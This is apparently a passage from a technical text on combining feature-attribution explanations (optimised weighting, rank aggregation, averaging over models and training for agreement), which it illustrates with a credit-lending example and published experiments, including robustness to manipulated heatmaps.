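Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the members' weights separately for each prediction. The weights are nonnegative, sum to 1, and minimise a chosen metric such as infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effects of random changes to the input. The infidelity of the mixture φ = Σⱼ wⱼEⱼ is quadratic in the weights wⱼ, so standard software finds the global minimum. The method works for any metric that is an average squared distance between a linear function of the attribution and a target. One such metric is a squared version of the stability metric Avg-Sensitivity.

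Their first theorem is the same identity as before, with a measurable target in place of the unknown T. The optimised mixture also can't do worse on the metric than its best member, because giving that member all the weight is one of the options. In practice, the analyst estimates the weights from m random changes, so the mixture may fall short of the best possible one. The second theorem limits the shortfall, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

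C √(4 log(16k/δ) / m)

for k members and a constant C that depends on the metric. Quadrupling the number of random changes halves this limit.

We can calculate the best weights for the running example, keeping the three lists in their original units. If each feature has a 50% chance of being set to 0, the best mixture is two thirds Integrated Gradients and one third occlusion. It gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.30) and has an infidelity of 0.083, compared with 0.125 for the best single method. If the features change by only 0.1, the best mixture is 90% gradient and 10% occlusion, which gives (0, 0, 0.57) and predicts every change in the output exactly. The guarantors rank first in the first mixture but last in the second. The theorems guarantee an improvement on the metric, but the analyst still has to decide which feature changes she cares about.

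Decker and colleagues chose the weights with 50 random changes and tested them on 200 new ones, using 500 photographs for each network. Infidelity, the metric they had optimised, was 7% to 13% lower in this test than for the best single method across five networks. In a separate test of stability, with partly different methods and networks, Avg-Sensitivity was 15% to 32% lower. The plain mean did much worse here than in Rieger and Hansen's test. It was worse than the best single method on all five networks for infidelity and on four of five for stability.

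They also tested the weights on metrics they had not optimised. Weights chosen for infidelity with blurred pixels still gave the best or nearly the best infidelity when black or average-coloured pixels replaced the blur. In ROAD, a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and measures the loss of confidence, these weights beat the plain mean but lost to guided backpropagation at all three removal levels. The weights chosen for stability did best. Improving one measure of faithfulness may therefore not improve another.

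Optimising stability alone is risky because a map that barely depends on the model can easily be stable. Guided backpropagation, for example, was the most stable single method on three of the five networks but failed the original weight-randomisation check. Decker and colleagues recommend minimising the sum of infidelity and sensitivity by default, which reduces this risk.

For many methods, the best weight ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method is good enough for every prediction. The variation made sense in one case, where they combined six versions of LIME and the versions that highlight fewer patches got more weight for small objects than for large ones. But varying weights make attributions hard to compare. Income may score higher for one applicant than for another because their explanations weighted the methods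 differently.

Another option is to average one method over similar inputs. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) combine an input's Shapley values with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data to make the explanation less sensitive to small changes. The drawback is that averaging can blur real changes in the model's behaviour, as it would for neighbours on both sides of the lender's cap.

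### Combining ranks

Ranks avoid the problem of units, although they discard the sizes of the scores. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, use them because a mean can hide a disagreement about sign. If three methods give a feature scores of v, v and −2v, the mean is 0, and the feature looks irrelevant even though every method considers it relevant. Their rule for feature i is

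scoreᵢ = (weighted average of the feature's ranks) × (1 + 0.15nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of methods that disagree about the sign, and a low score means an important feature. The weights are larger where a method's own score is close to zero.

The penalty has little effect on the top-ranked features, where it would matter most. If all three methods rank a feature first but one gives it a different sign, the feature scores 1.15 and stays ahead of a feature ranked second. With the same disagreement about sign, a feature ranked tenth scores 11.5 and drops below the eleventh.

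Vascotto and colleagues used their own rule to combine DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP on eight tabular datasets. They tested how stable the combined ranking was when the input changed slightly, and whether unstable rankings flagged inputs on which three networks predicted different classes. Neither test measures faithfulness. With realistic changes to the input, their rule flagged these disagreements between networks better than the plain mean did on four of the seven datasets where the second test applied.

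They also found that the ensemble's stability fell between that of its least and most stable members, and they treat the most stable member's stability as an upper limit. This limit doesn't hold in general, since Decker and colleagues' optimised mixtures were more stable than any of their members.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that explains predictions with rules. It scores each method on complexity, faithfulness and stability, and uses a decision-making formula to turn the three scores into a weight for that method. Each feature's final score is the sum, over the methods, of the method's weight times 1/rank², where rank is the feature's rank under that method.

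Chatterjee and colleagues evaluated the ensemble on the same three metrics, with only five or ten predictions per dataset. Its clearest advantage was on complexity, but their complexity measure depends only on the list of ranks. Every ranking of d features without ties uses the ranks 1 to d, so scores can differ only because of ties. SHAP had the best stability on every dataset. Their main aim was to avoid the worst result on any metric, but on one credit dataset the ensemble was last or joint last for faithfulness in the main comparison.

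*WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) combines six kinds of explanation into one global ranking and uses a test that is independent of its own formula. It applies min–max scaling and weights each local explanation by the model's confidence. For a predicted probability p, the weight is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.96 at p = 0.99. Uncertain predictions therefore affect the ranking less, but a lender may care most about the applicants who receive them.

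The experiment used six datasets generated from known formulas, each using three or four features, and six kinds of model trained on each dataset. The test was whether the features in the formula ranked highest. WISCA found them all with every model on four of the datasets, including both regression datasets, where no other combination rule did. Voting did at least as well as WISCA on three of the four classification datasets. Overall, WISCA matched but did not beat the most reliable single method, which is still useful when nobody knows in advance which method that is. The test treats the formula as the right answer, although a model may have learned a different rule.

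### Resistance to manipulation

Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can alter an input to change its attribution without changing the prediction. Rieger and Hansen simulated this by changing photographs almost invisibly until each one's heatmap resembled that of a different image. Their simulated attacker knew everything about the network but could not modify it.

An attack on one method carried over poorly to another. In the illustrated example, an attack on guided backpropagation changed LRP's heatmap much less, so an analyst who keeps her choice of method secret already has some protection. In the next experiment, the attacker directly targeted the mean of the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. The table shows how much closer the attack brought each heatmap to the one the attacker wanted, averaged over 100 images.

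| Method under attack | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The mean was harder to manipulate, probably because a change that fools one member moves the mean by a third as much. But a rise of 0.54 is still a substantial success for the attacker, and on mean squared error, a third measure, the ensemble was barely better than the gradient. These results also don't apply to a company that controls its own model, because it can change the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen cite earlier work in which attackers did this and fooled every method considered.

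### Whether the average means anything

The most basic objection is that an average of different quantities doesn't measure anything specific. After we scale and average sensitivities and contributions, income's score of 0.74 is neither its sensitivity nor its share of the 1.3 points, and it doesn't predict the effect of any particular change.

One option is to combine only methods that measure the same thing. Two estimates of the same Shapley values differ by sampling error, so averaging them makes sense. Averaging Integrated Gradients over several baselines also has a clear meaning, because the averaged attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output at those baselines.

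Another reply is that optimised weights give the mixture the purpose of predicting the effects of a stated set of changes. But an analyst who can measure those effects could fit an attribution to them directly. In the running example, with features going to 0, the best direct fit is (0.375, 0.375, 0.175). Its infidelity is 0.078, slightly lower than the mixture's 0.083. Fitting directly seems better for a table with a few columns. For a photograph with 50,000 pixels, 50 measurements are far too few to fit a score for each pixel, but they may be enough to choose seven weights.

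The methods in an ensemble can also all miss the same feature. If every method gives the guarantors 0, as the gradient and occlusion do, the ensemble gives them 0 whatever the weights, and the spread doesn't reveal the problem because the methods agree. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble can inherit a weakness shared by all its methods, and they recommend choosing a diverse set. However, this makes the other problem worse, because a diverse set is more likely to include methods that measure different things.

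Members may also agree because of something other than the model. For example, several image methods tend to highlight edges. Averaging cancels the differences between the maps and keeps what they share, so it could strengthen these edges. An analyst can check for this by computing the ensemble for a network with random weights and comparing it with an edge detector. In Rieger and Hansen's test, the ensemble beat an edge detector on every network.

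Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, show that averaged scores may come from methods that agree little. In their credit-risk system, they average SHAP and LIME scores after min–max scaling, hoping that consensus will suppress each method's quirks. The two methods' top-ten lists shared 80% of their features, but two random top-ten lists drawn from the system's 17 features would share 59% on average. The order was much less consistent, with a Kendall's τ of 0.43 that was not significantly different from zero.

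They also report that the more common sign of income's attribution appeared for only 53% of applicants. They treat this as instability, but a stable method could give the same result. If the baseline is a typical applicant, income should lower the estimated risk for people who earn more than the baseline applicant and raise it for people who earn less.

The system then passed the leading features to a small language model, which wrote the explanation. In one audited case, the model described three factors as increasing the risk when, according to the attributions, they reduced it. This shows that the explanation an applicant receives can reverse the sign of a careful attribution. The error happened after the averaging, so it isn't evidence against ensembles.

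### One method, many models

We can also keep a single method and average its results over several models. For the gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the result has an exact meaning. With the same settings throughout, each of them gives an average of models the average of their attributions:

φ of (f₁ + … + f_M)/M = (φ of f₁ + … + φ of f_M)/M

If a lender scores applicants with the average of thirty models, the average of the models' attributions therefore equals the attribution of the lender's score. This equality doesn't hold for squared derivatives, ranks or separately scaled lists, or when the lender combines its models nonlinearly. Pratama and Tseng's system feeds the outputs of five models into a small neural network, so they rightly applied SHAP to the whole system instead of averaging the five models' attributions.

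Averaging over models also suits someone who wants to learn about the world, like the pathologist studying tumours. Averaging the gradient maps of the thirty image classifiers that Woerl and colleagues trained would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from about 0.59 to about 3.2 if the maps vary independently.

Correlated features limit what such an average can achieve. Suppose again that the guarantors are spouses who always promise the same share. Half of all training runs produce a model that uses min(1, 2a), and the other half produce one that uses min(1, 2b). We might want a ranking with three properties:

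- It is faithful, so it puts the promise that a model uses above the one it ignores.
- It is stable, so retraining doesn't change it.
- It is decisive, so it always puts one promise above the other.

No method can provide all three. A faithful ranking must put a above b for the first model and below b for the second, so it changes with retraining. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a and b are equal in every record. When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, enough data may eventually favour one of them, but with ordinary amounts of data the ranking can be just as unstable.

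The remedy is to give up decisiveness. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0, 0.3) for one model and (0, 1, 0.3) for the other. The long-run average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), a tie between the guarantors. A few runs will rarely average to an exact tie. If three models out of five use a, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, but the standard error of that 0.2 difference is about 0.45, so an analyst shouldn't rank one guarantor above the other. She could also treat the couple as a single feature, which would score 1 in every model.

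The tie is accurate for someone studying which features predict repayment, but it is wrong for an applicant assessed by one particular model, because that model gave no weight to one of the spouses.

### Training a model so that methods agree

Instead of combining attributions afterwards, developers can train the model so that the methods disagree less. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

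Loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement between two attribution methods

A larger λ gives more weight to agreement. On three datasets, this increased agreement on new inputs, even between methods that the penalty did not include. There was a trade-off between agreement and accuracy.

A model can reduce the penalty by becoming closer to linear, because many methods agree on a linear model once the analyst has chosen a baseline and decided between sensitivities and contributions. In the running example, the linear function closest to min(1, a + b), for promises spread evenly from 0 to 1, is 1/3 + (a + b)/2. It captures 75% of the variance of the original term, and the explanations would agree. But the lender would be using a worse model, because this function gives a third of a point to an applicant with no guarantors and keeps adding points after the promises already cover the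 loan.

That may be worthwhile if the loss of accuracy is small and people have to rely on the explanations. However, a developer could in principle train a model so that the methods agree on a harmless-looking feature. The approach also doesn't help an auditor examining a model a bank already uses, since retraining would replace the model she was asked to explain.
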